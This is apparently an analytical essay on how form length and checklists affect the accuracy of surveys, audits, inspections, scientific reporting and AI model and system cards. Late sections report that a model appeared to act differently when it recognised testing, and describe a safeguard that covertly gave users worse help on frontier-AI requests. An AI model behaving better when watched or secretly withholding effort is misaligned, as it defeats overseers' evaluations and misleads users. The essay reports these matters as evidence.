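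A recent telephone experiment suggests that a long survey can get misleadingly good ratings if only the people who finish it are asked. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025), an AI interviewer called 104 members of an American survey panel to ask either 123 questions or a subset of 46. Seventy people picked up, 41 answered at least one question and 30 finished. Those who finished rated the two versions about equally. But only 57% of the people who started the long version finished it, compared with 73% across both versions, so many of those who disliked it had probably hung up before the rating question. A few days later, human interviewers called back and also reached some people who had quit. This time, respondents rated the short version better.

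This experiment had only 30 completed surveys and didn't compare the answers, so it can't show whether length affects accuracy. It does show how a long form can seem fine if you ask only the people who completed it. A regulator surveying companies about a voluntary AI form could easily make this mistake.

### Learning to answer "no"

Many long forms use filter questions, whose answers decide whether follow-up questions come next. Filters shorten the form for people to whom a topic doesn't apply, but they also show everyone else that they can finish sooner by answering as if it doesn't.

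Bach, Eckman and Daikeler (2020), in *Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents*, give an example about jobs. Respondents who answer yes to "Have you ever held a full-time job?" are asked about the dates, weekly hours and industry. When the survey then asks "Have you ever held a part-time job?", they know that another yes will lead to another round of questions. Researchers can instead ask all the filter questions before any follow-ups, so that people answer them before learning that each yes leads to more questions. If researchers assign people to the two orders at random, a difference in the number of yes answers has to come from the order.

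In all four of the datasets that Bach and colleagues analysed, people said yes less often when the follow-ups came immediately:

| Survey | Respondents | "Yes" with all filters first | "Yes" with immediate follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, web, April 2012 | 3,767 | 42.9% | 36.6% |
| Netherlands, web, May 2012 | 3,601 | 43.3% | 35.6% |
| United States, face to face, 2013 | 304 | 49.5% | 46.2% |
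| Germany, telephone, 2011 | 1,200 | 42.4% | 37.9% |

If the figures from asking all the filter questions first are correct, asking follow-ups immediately after each filter suppressed between 7% and 18% of the yes answers. The American sample was small, and its gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Bach and colleagues found little sign of the pattern they had predicted, that the people who were hardest to recruit would avoid follow-ups more than others. That is mildly reassuring about companies that fill in a form only because they have to.

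The same behaviour may affect the official measure of American inflation, which draws on the Consumer Expenditure Survey. In *Underreporting of Purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey*, Eckman (2021) compared that survey with a web survey that tried both question orders, and estimated that three sections of the official survey understate household purchases by about five percentage points.

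A gap between the two orders doesn't by itself show which is more accurate, because people might say yes too readily when all the filters come first. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) checked the German survey's answers against administrative records. It found strong support for the idea that people learn to say no, and more accurate answers when all the filters came first, though the underreporting doesn't always occur.

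An earlier experiment makes the remedy look less certain. *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format* (Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues, 2011) also checked some of the answers, and found no gain in accuracy from putting the filters first. More of the follow-up answers were missing in that format, too. The gap in yes answers between the two formats grew with the number of filters and was larger when the follow-ups were difficult, so it would be particularly large on a long technical form, which has many filters and difficult follow-ups.

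An AI form that opens with "Does the system process personal data?" invites the same response. A yes might bring questions about which data, where they came from, who can see them and how long the organisation keeps them. The wording is loose enough that a team whose system reads customer emails might conveniently decide that it doesn't "process" personal data because it never stores the names. That one answer can skip a whole section, and the form will still count as complete.

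Teams filling in AI risk questionnaires may be more tempted to answer falsely than people in the experiments were. A survey respondent who denies having bought shoes saves a minute or two, but a team that denies processing personal data can save days of work and make its system look safer. However, a company, unlike a survey respondent, may face penalties for a false answer.

Asking all the filter questions first would probably help less on an AI form, because a team can usually read the whole form before starting and see which follow-up questions each yes triggers. It might be better to require some work for a no as well, for example by asking how the team checked. None of these experiments tried that, but it would remove part of the reason to give a false no. Eckman and colleagues compared answers with other records, and an official could do the same using, for example, the product's own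 privacy notice.

Experience with a form doesn't necessarily make people's answers worse. Eckman's *Motivated Misreporting* describes a later analysis of more than 10,000 people who took the Consumer Expenditure Survey four times. The quality of their answers tended to improve, even though they could have learned to avoid the follow-up questions.

### Giving each respondent part of the form

If late answers are worse, one solution is to ask each person fewer questions. In a split questionnaire, each respondent gets part of the full set, and statisticians fill in the missing answers from patterns in the answers they have. If each respondent answers two thirds of the questions, and the omitted third varies between respondents, researchers can still estimate results for every question.

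Peytchev and Peytcheva used their diet and exercise data to test whether splitting a questionnaire reduces measurement error. They simulated the split by taking the group that got the questions early, deleting the answers of a random third of the people, and filling each gap 25 times with predictions based on answers to other questions. The spread among the 25 versions shows how uncertain the predictions are.

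They then compared the results with the complete early answers, which they treated as the truth. The late answers were off by an average of 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, and the split questionnaire by 0.06. The mean squared error, which also counts the uncertainty from the filled-in answers, was 0.22 for the late answers and 0.01 for the split questionnaire.

This comparison favours the split questionnaire, because two thirds of its data are the same answers that the comparison treats as correct. Body mass index is a more independent check. The complete early answers explained 25% of its variation, and the late ones explained 17%. Answers from the split questionnaire explained 18% when the gaps were filled with the standard method and 22% with another method. So on this measure, splitting the questionnaire and using the standard method lost nearly all of the benefit of asking early.

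Splitting a survey doesn't reliably get more people to answer. Hanson and colleagues mention a test in the European Values Study in which the full questionnaire and shorter versions that each covered part of it had similar response rates. Peytchev and colleagues (2020) split a 30-minute survey into two 15-minute parts and asked the same people to complete each part separately. Fewer people completed both parts than completed the single long version.

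For AI, a split questionnaire could work for a regulator who wants to know about a whole sector. To estimate how many hospitals test their diagnostic software for bias, the regulator could ask each hospital two thirds of the questions and combine the results. A split questionnaire wouldn't work for an official deciding whether one hospital may use one system. The answers to questions that hospital wasn't asked would be predicted from similar hospitals' answers, and the official needs to know whether this hospital is different.

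### When an organisation fills in the form

Participants in these experiments mostly answered questions about themselves or their households, from memory and in one sitting. An organisation is more likely to work on an AI risk questionnaire over several weeks, using records and the knowledge of several people. None of the experiments tested those conditions directly, so some of the evidence has to come from research on response burden.

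Yan and Williams (2022), in *Response Burden*, define response burden as the hardship respondents feel, rather than the questionnaire's length in pages or minutes. They separate the burden people expect when the request arrives, the burden that builds up while they answer, and the burden of being asked again. People who expect a heavy task are less likely to take part, while people who feel burdened midway are more likely to quit, skip questions or take mental shortcuts.

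Yan and Williams wrote mainly about household surveys, where one person goes through all of this. In a company, the manager who sees how long the form is may hand it to an employee who has no choice about taking it. The employee usually can't abandon the form, so the strain is more likely to lead to guesses or text copied from last year's form. A study that looks only for blank answers would miss these answers.

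Guesses like the ones companies made on Census Bureau forms are also harder to spot than the omissions in Liberia and Malawi. The omissions lowered average totals, so researchers could detect them by comparing groups. A company's guesses may be too high or too low, so comparing averages might not reveal them.

A team that spends an hour a day on a form can also rest in between, so the time since the first question probably matters much less than it did in the interviews. But the team has a deadline, and the answers most at risk are the ones it leaves until last, perhaps because they need data from a supplier or from a colleague who is slow to reply. Moving an important question to page one won't protect it if the answer is hard to find. Designers could instead ask for the hardest items separately, with an earlier deadline.

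Dividing a long form among several respondents can make it easier, since ten departments may each find thirty questions quite manageable. But it also creates a new way for filter questions to go wrong. If a product manager answers no to the opening question about personal data, the privacy team may never see the questions it could have answered correctly, even if everyone is well rested and honest.

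There is a little evidence that organisations tolerate repeated requests, as Lynn's panel members did. Yan and Williams note that farm businesses that got several survey requests were not found to take part less in future. Again, this concerns willingness to respond, not the accuracy of the answers.

The result about filter questions seems the most likely of these to apply to AI forms, because it depends on an incentive that organisations share and not on memory or tiredness. The losses over a two-hour interview apply less well to a large company with specialist staff, but they could apply almost directly to a small start-up where the founder answers all 320 questions of a customer's security form in one evening.

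## Auditors and inspectors who work from checklists

Food inspectors and financial auditors fill in long forms at work, usually about somebody else's organisation. They are trained and work from records and observation, so they resemble the staff who complete AI risk questionnaires more closely than the households in the survey experiments do. Unlike survey respondents, they also have to turn the answers into a verdict, and a checklist can make that verdict worse even if every answer on it is correct.

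### Red flags for fraud

Auditors have to judge how likely it is that a company's managers have falsified its accounts. Many use a list of warning signs, called red flags, such as managers' bonuses that depend on reported earnings. The official American list has grown, much as AI risk questionnaires have. One auditing standard identified 25 red flags and its replacement identified 42, according to *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007).

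Two experiments suggest that checklists can make auditors worse at recognising fraud. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) reports that in Pincus (1989), auditors who had to use a red-flag questionnaire were less likely to recognise a fraud case than auditors who had none. Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case, and those who used a standard checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those who didn't.

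The usual explanation is that most answers on such a list are reassuring, even at a fraudulent company. If a company shows four red flags, an auditor might record four warnings and 21 reassuring answers on the 25-item list, but four warnings and 38 reassuring answers on the 42-item list. An auditor who goes by the general impression will worry less after completing the longer list, because warnings make up under 10% of the answers instead of 16%. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, and a later section covers it in readers of AI documents.

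Worrying less isn't always a mistake, though, because the absence of a warning sign can be real evidence of honesty. Suppose each red flag appears at 9% of fraudulent companies and 3% of honest ones, independently of the others. Each flag that is present then triples the odds of fraud, and each one that is absent multiplies them by 0.91/0.97, or about 0.94. For the company with four flags, the two lists multiply the odds by

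25 items: 3⁴ × 0.94²¹ ≈ 21

42 items: 3⁴ × 0.94³⁸ ≈ 7

So an auditor with the longer list should be much less worried. But if the 17 extra flags are equally common at honest and fraudulent companies, their absence isn't evidence either way, and the multiplier should stay at 21. Whether dilution is an error therefore depends on how well the added items separate the two kinds of company. Moyes reports that audit partners surveyed by Albrecht and Romney in 1986 thought only a third of the red flags they saw were significant predictors of fraud. That was an older list, and the survey recorded the partners' opinions without testing them against actual frauds.

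The same reasoning limits what Asare and Wright's experiment can show. Their company had committed fraud, so anything that calmed the auditors would look harmful. The same checklist might have prevented false alarms at honest companies, and a study needs both kinds of case to find out. Eining, Jones and Loebbecke (1997) came closer to such a study. In van Rinsum and colleagues' summary, auditors with a checklist were no better at assessing the probability of management fraud than auditors without one. This suggests that the checklist neither helped nor harmed those assessments. Auditors who used an expert system, a more advanced computer aid, did get better at telling fraud from non-fraud.

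A checklist can also lead auditors to concentrate on the listed signs and neglect the rest. Similarly, people who use automated aids sometimes fail to act on a visible problem because the aid didn't prompt them. A longer list should help here because it omits fewer signs. Adding forty questions to an AI risk questionnaire may therefore leave fewer hazards unconsidered, but also make the serious answers easier to overlook.

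### Where checklists help

Other experiments have had better results. Bierstaker and Thibodeau (2006) found that auditors with a questionnaire about a company's internal controls identified more weaknesses than auditors without one. Lowe and Reckers (2000) tested an aid that made auditors think about the harm a favourable opinion could do. Auditors who used it were more willing to insist that a client write down the value of obsolete stock, even though the client explicitly did not want to.

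Lists generally seem to help people find things, but to work less well when people have to combine many findings into one judgment. In one exception, Bonner, Libby and Nelson found in 1996 that a checklist that helped auditors recall relevant knowledge also improved their probability estimates.

Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that critics have blamed checklists in general for the faults of badly designed ones. In the experiments that gave fraud checklists their poor reputation, individual auditors often got a generic list and combined the answers using their own judgment. Boritz and Timoshenko reviewed research from auditing and other fields and proposed two main changes:

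- Fit the checklist to the client's circumstances and to the particular task of assessing fraud risk.
- Combine the answers with a formal model, such as a scoring rule, instead of leaving that to the auditor's judgment.

They conclude that fraud checklists with these features could work better than the experiments imply, although their paper is a review and did not test the improved checklist. The result with the expert system fits their argument, but Simon, Smith and Zimbelman (2018) give a reason for caution. Auditing standards recommend rating a risk's likelihood and magnitude separately, which sounds like a step towards a formal model. In their experiments, auditors who did so were less concerned about high-risk fraud schemes than auditors who gave one overall rating. People outside auditing reacted in the same way. An AI impact assessment that asks separately how likely and how severe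 each harm is might have the same effect.

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment already combines its answers by formula, so it meets one of the conditions if its points reflect how much each answer matters. A buyer who forms an overall impression from a vendor's 320 answers is in much the same position as the auditors with the generic red-flag list. Customising the questions would be harder for AI forms, because a standard set exists partly to let buyers compare vendors and to spare vendors from answering new questions for every customer. But a standard form could still have a short section for each type of use, so that a hospital and a bank get different questions.

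### A complete form can make people lenient

Van Rinsum and colleagues ran an experiment on a different type of list, the disclosure checklist, which shows whether a company's accounts contain every item that the accounting rules require. It doesn't show whether the company chose sensible methods to calculate those items.

The participants were 55 experienced auditors at a Big Four firm in the Netherlands. They read about a fictional company whose accounting was aggressive, meaning it stretched the rules without breaking them to change the reported profit. The company had made all the required disclosures. Half of the auditors completed a disclosure checklist before judging whether the accounting was acceptable, and the rest made the judgment without completing one first.

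Auditors who had filled in the checklist were more willing to accept the aggressive accounting. Since the checklist contained no information about whether the methods were appropriate, it shouldn't have affected that judgment. The effect was stronger among auditors who believed that management had hired them than among those who believed that an independent audit committee had. Van Rinsum and colleagues suggest that people lean towards conclusions that will please whoever they answer to, and that a completed checklist makes such conclusions easier to justify. The auditors were split into four groups by checklist condition and type of client, with only about fourteen in each, so the finding about who hired them in particular needs repeating.

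The auditors apparently took completeness as a sign of soundness. An official who has just confirmed that a system card contains every item California requires could just as easily become more confident in the system. It might help to have one person check for completeness and another, who hasn't seen the result of that check, judge the risks.

Some businesspeople described a similar problem in real audits when they replied to a 2010 European Commission consultation paper. They complained that auditors were concentrating on checklists to satisfy their own inspectors, at the expense of professional judgment. Duncan and Whittington, in *Reflecting on Whether Checklists Can Tick the Box for Cloud Security*, extend the criticism to cloud computing, where they say all standards depend on checklists. They draw on research from other fields and expect the weaknesses to be worse in cloud services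 because the technology changes fast. AI products change at least as quickly, and vendor questionnaires such as the AI-CAIQ originated in cloud security.

### One page about one fraud

*Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development* (2018) compared checklists with stories as ways to tell auditors what fraud looks like. Each story was a one-page account of the key facts in an American enforcement case. In one experiment, novices who read stories came to organise their knowledge of fraud more like experts than those who read checklists did. In another, auditors who read stories made judgments closer to experts' than auditors who used checklists did.

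Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022), in *Fraud Risk Assessment*, summarise these experiments for practitioners and report that one Big Four firm changed its fraud training as a result. A story shows how several warning signs fit together, which a checklist leaves the reader to work out. But the experiments measured agreement with experts, who can be wrong. The stories also differed from the checklists in form, not just length, so their shortness may explain little of the benefit. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a one-page account of how a similar system failed, which an official could read before the vendor's answers.

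Discussion may also help. Carpenter (2007) had audit teams brainstorm about how a company might be committing fraud. The teams produced fewer ideas than their members had produced alone, but more good ones. Their ratings of the fraud risk also rose. The rise was larger when there really was fraud, which makes this better evidence than the red-flag experiments offer.

### Inspectors late in the day

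Field evidence suggests that inspectors get less strict as they work. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections of restaurants and other businesses that handle food. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations at each successive inspection of the day. If that compounds, the fifth business of the day gets about 12% fewer citations than it would have got as the first. Ibanez and Toffel checked whether inspectors were leaving the cleaner businesses until last, but this didn't explain the drop.

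The study varied how many inspections the inspectors did in a day, not how long their checklists were, so it can't show whether a hundred-item inspection is less accurate than a fifty-item one. It applies more directly to an official reviewing many AI forms than to a team filling one in.

Tiredness may not be the only cause. Inspectors recorded 5.07% fewer violations when an inspection risked keeping them at work past their usual finishing time. Recording a violation takes time and effort, so an inspector who wants to go home has a reason not to look hard, much as survey respondents who learned that "no" gets them out of follow-up questions had a reason to give that answer.

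Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at a business for each additional violation at the one they had inspected just before it. Seeing a business whose record had worsened made them stricter at the next one, while seeing one whose record had improved made no difference. An AI system's rating could similarly depend on which vendor's form the official read just before.

It isn't obvious how much of this an agency could prevent. According to Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the data include 5,328 first inspections of the day and 3,618 second ones, and on a third of working days the inspector made only one visit. The published article, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2019), estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations in a generous scenario where the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and those of the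 previous visit doubled. An easier precaution for officials who review AI forms would be to read the riskiest applications first thing in the morning.

### The same form with different incentives

The strongest evidence on what makes a completed form accurate comes from a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the trial, which covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Every year, each plant had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times, measured the pollution and submitted a report in a standard format.

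The reports were often fiction. Plants in the comparison group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped the measurements. Duflo and colleagues sent independent engineers to repeat the readings, and for soot and dust from boiler chimneys the results barely resembled the auditors' figures:

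| Boiler readings in the comparison group | Auditors | Independent engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

Half of the plants, chosen at random, were in a reformed system. The research team assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate that covered the cost of the work. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors whose figures were closer to the rechecks earned more, up to 52,500 rupees per audit compared with 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

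False reports of compliance fell by 80%, to about 5% of readings. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so they already knew how to take accurate readings.

None of these reforms changed the form. The reports covered the same pollutants in both groups, and their accuracy depended on who paid the auditor and whether anyone would check. The trial didn't vary the form's length, so length may still have an effect, but the results suggest that shortening a form would achieve little if the people who fill it in have good reason to give false answers. Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed, though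 they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

AI risk questionnaires usually have no outside auditor, so the conflict of interest is even stronger than the one in Gujarat. A regulator can't randomly assign a company to describe somebody else's system, but it could recheck a random sample of the answers. If it rechecks one in five, there is a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) that it will check at least one of a company's three false answers.

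Fatigue aside, a longer form takes more work to check. Rechecking a fifth of the answers means six checks on a 30-question form and 64 on a 320-question form. An agency with time for only six checks per form would examine fewer than 2% of the answers on the long one, and if three of those answers were false, it would have less than a 6% chance of checking any of them. The type of question also affects whether an answer can be checked. An engineer can measure a chimney again, and an official can rerun a bias test if the company hands over the model and the data, but nobody can repeat a measurement or test to check the answer to "Have you considered the effects on vulnerable groups?"

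### A checklist that nobody checked

Since 2010, scientists who experiment on animals have had a reporting checklist called ARRIVE. It lists what a paper should include about its methods, such as how the researchers assigned animals to groups. Model cards are similar, in that a team describes its own work to outsiders who weren't there.

Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, tested the checklist at the journal *PLOS ONE*. They randomly split 1,689 submitted manuscripts into two groups. For one group, the journal emailed the authors that they had to complete the checklist and give the page where they had dealt with each item. The other group went through the normal process. Authors who ignored two requests could still proceed, and nobody at the journal compared the completed checklists with the papers.

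The journal accepted 672 of the papers, and trained reviewers who didn't know which group a paper belonged to scored each one on the 38 parts of the checklist. No paper in either group met all of them. The median paper met 37% of the parts without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one part, the description of the animals' living conditions, such as temperature and food, improved by more than chance could explain, rising from 52% of papers to 74%.

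Reporting of living conditions probably improved because authors can look up the room temperature after the experiment and add a sentence. A checklist at submission comes too late to conceal from researchers which animals received the treatment, and reporting of this safeguard was 19% in both groups. Reporting of random assignment rose from 29% to 41.5%, but Hair and colleagues didn't formally test that difference. Similarly, AI teams that get a form shortly before launch can describe the training data better, but they can't go back and run a test that needed six months.

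In the checklist group, 301 of the 332 accepted papers came with a completed form, and leaving out the other 31 hardly changed the results, so authors ignoring the emails wasn't the main reason for the missing information. Hundreds of authors filled in a form about what their papers contained, yet their papers still met well under half of the items. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found the same mismatch in three papers that included a checklist. Some authors had marked the health of the animals as "not relevant", for example. Three papers are very few, but their authors' answers look a lot like satisficing.

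Some of the items were hard to judge even for people with nothing to gain. Hair and colleagues measured how often two trained reviewers agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.90 on whether a paper's title named the species and −0.03 on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis for at least one test. If two careful readers can't agree on an answer, shortening the form won't make it accurate. Designers could test an AI form this way before publishing it by having two people answer the same questions about the same system.

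The group behind ARRIVE responded by asking experts from 19 countries to rank the items by how much they matter for judging whether a study's findings are reliable (Percie du Sert, Hurst and colleagues, 2020, *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0*). The top items became the "Essential 10", a minimum that journals should enforce first. Living conditions, the one part that had clearly improved in the trial, went into a second group of recommended items.

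The revision didn't really shorten the list. The full version has 21 items, one more than before, and the ten essential ones contain 22 separate parts. But a journal with little staff time now knows which items to spend it on. Percie du Sert and colleagues blame the old list's failure largely on the lack of enforcement, and think journals didn't have the resources to enforce all of it.

Hair and colleagues also point out that shorter checklists with more follow-up from editors have led to marked improvements elsewhere. The best-known case is the *Nature* journals, where reporting improved after editors made a checklist compulsory. But that evidence compares papers from before and after the change, and the editors worked hard to enforce the checklist, so its shortness may not be why reporting improved. There is better evidence for enforcement, including a randomised trial they cite by Cobo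 and colleagues (2011) at a medical journal, in which checking papers against reporting guidelines during peer review improved the final versions. To find out whether length also matters, a journal would have to enforce a ten-item list and a 38-item list equally strictly, which none of these studies did.

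## What published model cards and system cards leave out

Most AI developers, like the scientists in the ARRIVE trial, describe their own work without anyone checking it. They can also skip whole sections of a model card, and researchers have counted the gaps in more than 100,000 cards. These counts measure completeness, not accuracy, but they show which questions developers leave unanswered and give some clues about whether length is the cause.

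### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share an AI model. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, about 43% of them with a model card. *What's documented in AI?* reports how many of these 32,111 cards had each of the usual sections:

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models | Weekly change in all cards (percentage points) |
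|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% | +0.23 |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% | −0.28 |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% | −0.08 |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% | −0.17 |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% | +0.02 |

Developers wrote about limitations less often over time. The number of models was doubling every 22 weeks, so an influx of casual users may explain much of the decline. Only 8.1% of the cards that described a model's uses mentioned harmful or unsuitable ones.

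The figure for evaluation is probably too low. The software that analysed the cards deleted tables before searching the text, and developers often put test scores in tables.

*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 123,013 model cards from August 2025 into eight fields and score how complete each field was. All the cards were for models linked to a scientific paper, which should make them better documented than average. Even so, the fields for safety, ethics and performance (which includes measures of bias and factual accuracy) added almost nothing to the scores. Text models, 88% of the sample, had the least complete cards.

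A smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025), found fewer gaps. Of the 100 Hugging Face cards it examined, over 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and test scores. About 65% had something on safety tests, and about 60% had something on bias and on uses the model isn't suitable for. But many of the entries on safety and bias were superficial. The cards also had 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use the model, so any keyword search is likely to miss some sections. This could be another reason the 2022 figures were lower.

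In all three studies, developers described how they built a model more often than how it can fail. The studies' findings differ on how often developers report test scores.

### What the largest companies leave out

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on 100 indicators, each covering one thing a company could disclose about its main model. The average score was 41. The companies disclosed least about the training data and computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

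Companies usually published tests of their models' capabilities and risks, but often without the detail outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlap with its training data. A model that has seen the questions in training can get a misleadingly high score.

Developers on Hugging Face list their training settings but leave out risks, while the largest companies write at length about risks and disclose little about training. For example, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed, even though their system card is very long.

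How complete a company's disclosure appears depends heavily on which questions are scored. Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models on public documents they found through web searches. They put xAI at about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, the joint lowest score. One reason is that Mamirov and colleagues gave 45 of their 100 points to critical risks and safety tests, such as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Wan and colleagues had ten indicators on risks and their mitigation, and 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model.

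There were large gaps even on the list that favoured safety. Each topic was worth four points per model, or 200 points across the 50 models. The models lost 148 points on deception, 124 on hallucinations (answers the model makes up) and 116 on child safety.

The average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the research team tightened the criteria for several indicators and added companies, including xAI and Midjourney, which both scored 14. But companies also seem to have become more secretive. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before.

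### Are developers tired, uninformed or unwilling?

Respondent fatigue is one possible reason for the gaps. Developers might also lack the answers or prefer not to publish them.

Fatigue does not seem to be the main reason developers leave sections empty. If it were, they would leave later sections empty more often than earlier ones. Hugging Face's template puts uses and limitations before training, yet over four times as many developers wrote about training as about limitations. The average card is also only 191 words long, so writing one is unlikely to tire a developer.

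The order of sections is weak evidence, though, because developers can write a card in any order and software writes parts of it for them. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that matched the template of an automatic tool. Many training sections contain the sentence "The following hyperparameters were used during training", which also looks automatically generated. Software may fill in these sections wherever they come in the template, because it already has the information. A better test would put the sections in random order, as Jeong and colleagues did with their survey questions in Liberia and Malawi.

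The order of sections is more informative for the largest companies. Anthropic summarises a model's training in the first section of its system cards, where the number of parameters would take one line. Fatigue doesn't explain why a company would leave out this number and then write hundreds of pages.

Lack of knowledge better explains what model cards on Hugging Face leave out. Anyone who trains a model has a record of the settings, but finding out where it fails takes extra tests. Some developers also start from someone else's model and can only guess at its flaws. One card says the new model "may have the same biases" as the original.

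Many developers could have written more than they did. For an experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each. That is too little time to test a model for bias, but evidently enough for someone who knows the field to summarise a good deal of existing information.

The largest companies often know the answers they leave out. For the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers collected what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions that year, but not in 2025. It may not have calculated these figures for its newer model, though its 2024 report showed that it was able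 to.

Companies disclosed a lot of information once someone asked for it and published a ranking, so "reluctance" may be too strong a word for some of these omissions. Wan and colleagues think the scores mostly reflect how much priority a company gives to transparency. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of major developers, all scored near the middle, perhaps because they wanted to avoid a bad ranking but had little to gain from a good one.

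The number of questions can't explain why IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, because both companies faced the same 100 indicators. When given a list of 100 requests, companies also revealed more than they had published voluntarily. This suggests that long forms don't always discourage disclosure, although nobody checked whether the extra answers were accurate.

### System cards of 200 pages and more

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was 244 pages long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, followed two months later. It was 319 pages long, an increase of 31%, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* gives the length of the September card for the next versions as "200+" pages, so the cards don't get longer every time.

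The June card has at least eight main sections. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the latest card, from November, under 37 headings. Its first six sections cover training, the company's thresholds for dangerous abilities, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, and alignment. The alignment section is divided so finely that one test is numbered 6.6.2.1.1.

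OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the GPT-5.2 models, refers readers to two earlier cards for most of the safety measures. This avoids repetition, but readers need all three documents to learn what the measures are. In 2026 OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card as web pages, which makes a page count less meaningful, and released a short safety overview with it.

The contents of the cards also vary between companies. In Mamirov and colleagues' comparison, Google's card for Gemini 3 has detailed sections on training data, architecture and sustainability, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 is mostly about refusals, attacks and misuse. A longer card from one company may therefore omit information that a shorter card from another includes.

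Faced with 319 pages, even Mowshowitz wrote that at some point "you have to say 'okay sure'" and skip things. The November card's summary of training had no meaningful changes from earlier cards, and its assessment of the model's welfare had few surprises. Repeated text like this takes up readers' time, but it lets newcomers understand a card without having read the previous ones.

The more serious complaints are about short answers that long documents leave out. The November card has many results on whether the model could help someone make biological weapons, and Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model hasn't crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. Without that, readers can see that the numbers are rising but not how close they are to the threshold.

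Another example is the effect of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In the same card, Anthropic reports that this awareness appeared to influence the model's behaviour in 43% of automated behaviour tests, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. If the model behaves better when it notices a test, the card's other alignment results look too good. An estimate of that effect would help a reader more than many of the additional test results.

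Anthropic's lists of corrections give a little evidence about accuracy. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected the model's name on figures in three sections, the setting at which Fable 5 did best on one test, and a description of some results. In April it had removed a quotation that came from an older model. These are minor errors for such long documents, but they are only the ones someone noticed. Short cards have no similar list, so it's unclear whether length makes errors more common.

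### A disclosure that a shorter card might have dropped

The June card also shows that a longer card can disclose more. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests about developing the most advanced language models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". A customer could therefore have received deliberately worse help without knowing it. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted the passage within an hour of the card being posted there.

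Two days after the release, the card described a different safeguard, which switches to one of Anthropic's Opus models instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists the change and notes that the safeguard is now the same kind as the model's others. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that criticism contributed to the change.

A standard questionnaire would probably not have covered this, because the safeguard was new and nobody would have written a question about it. Anthropic could mention it because the card was free-form. But the disclosure took only a few sentences, so it would have fitted on a two-page card. The quick discovery also depended on the number of readers, because hundreds of strangers can divide up the reading of a famous system card, while one busy buyer may have to read all 320 of a vendor's answers.

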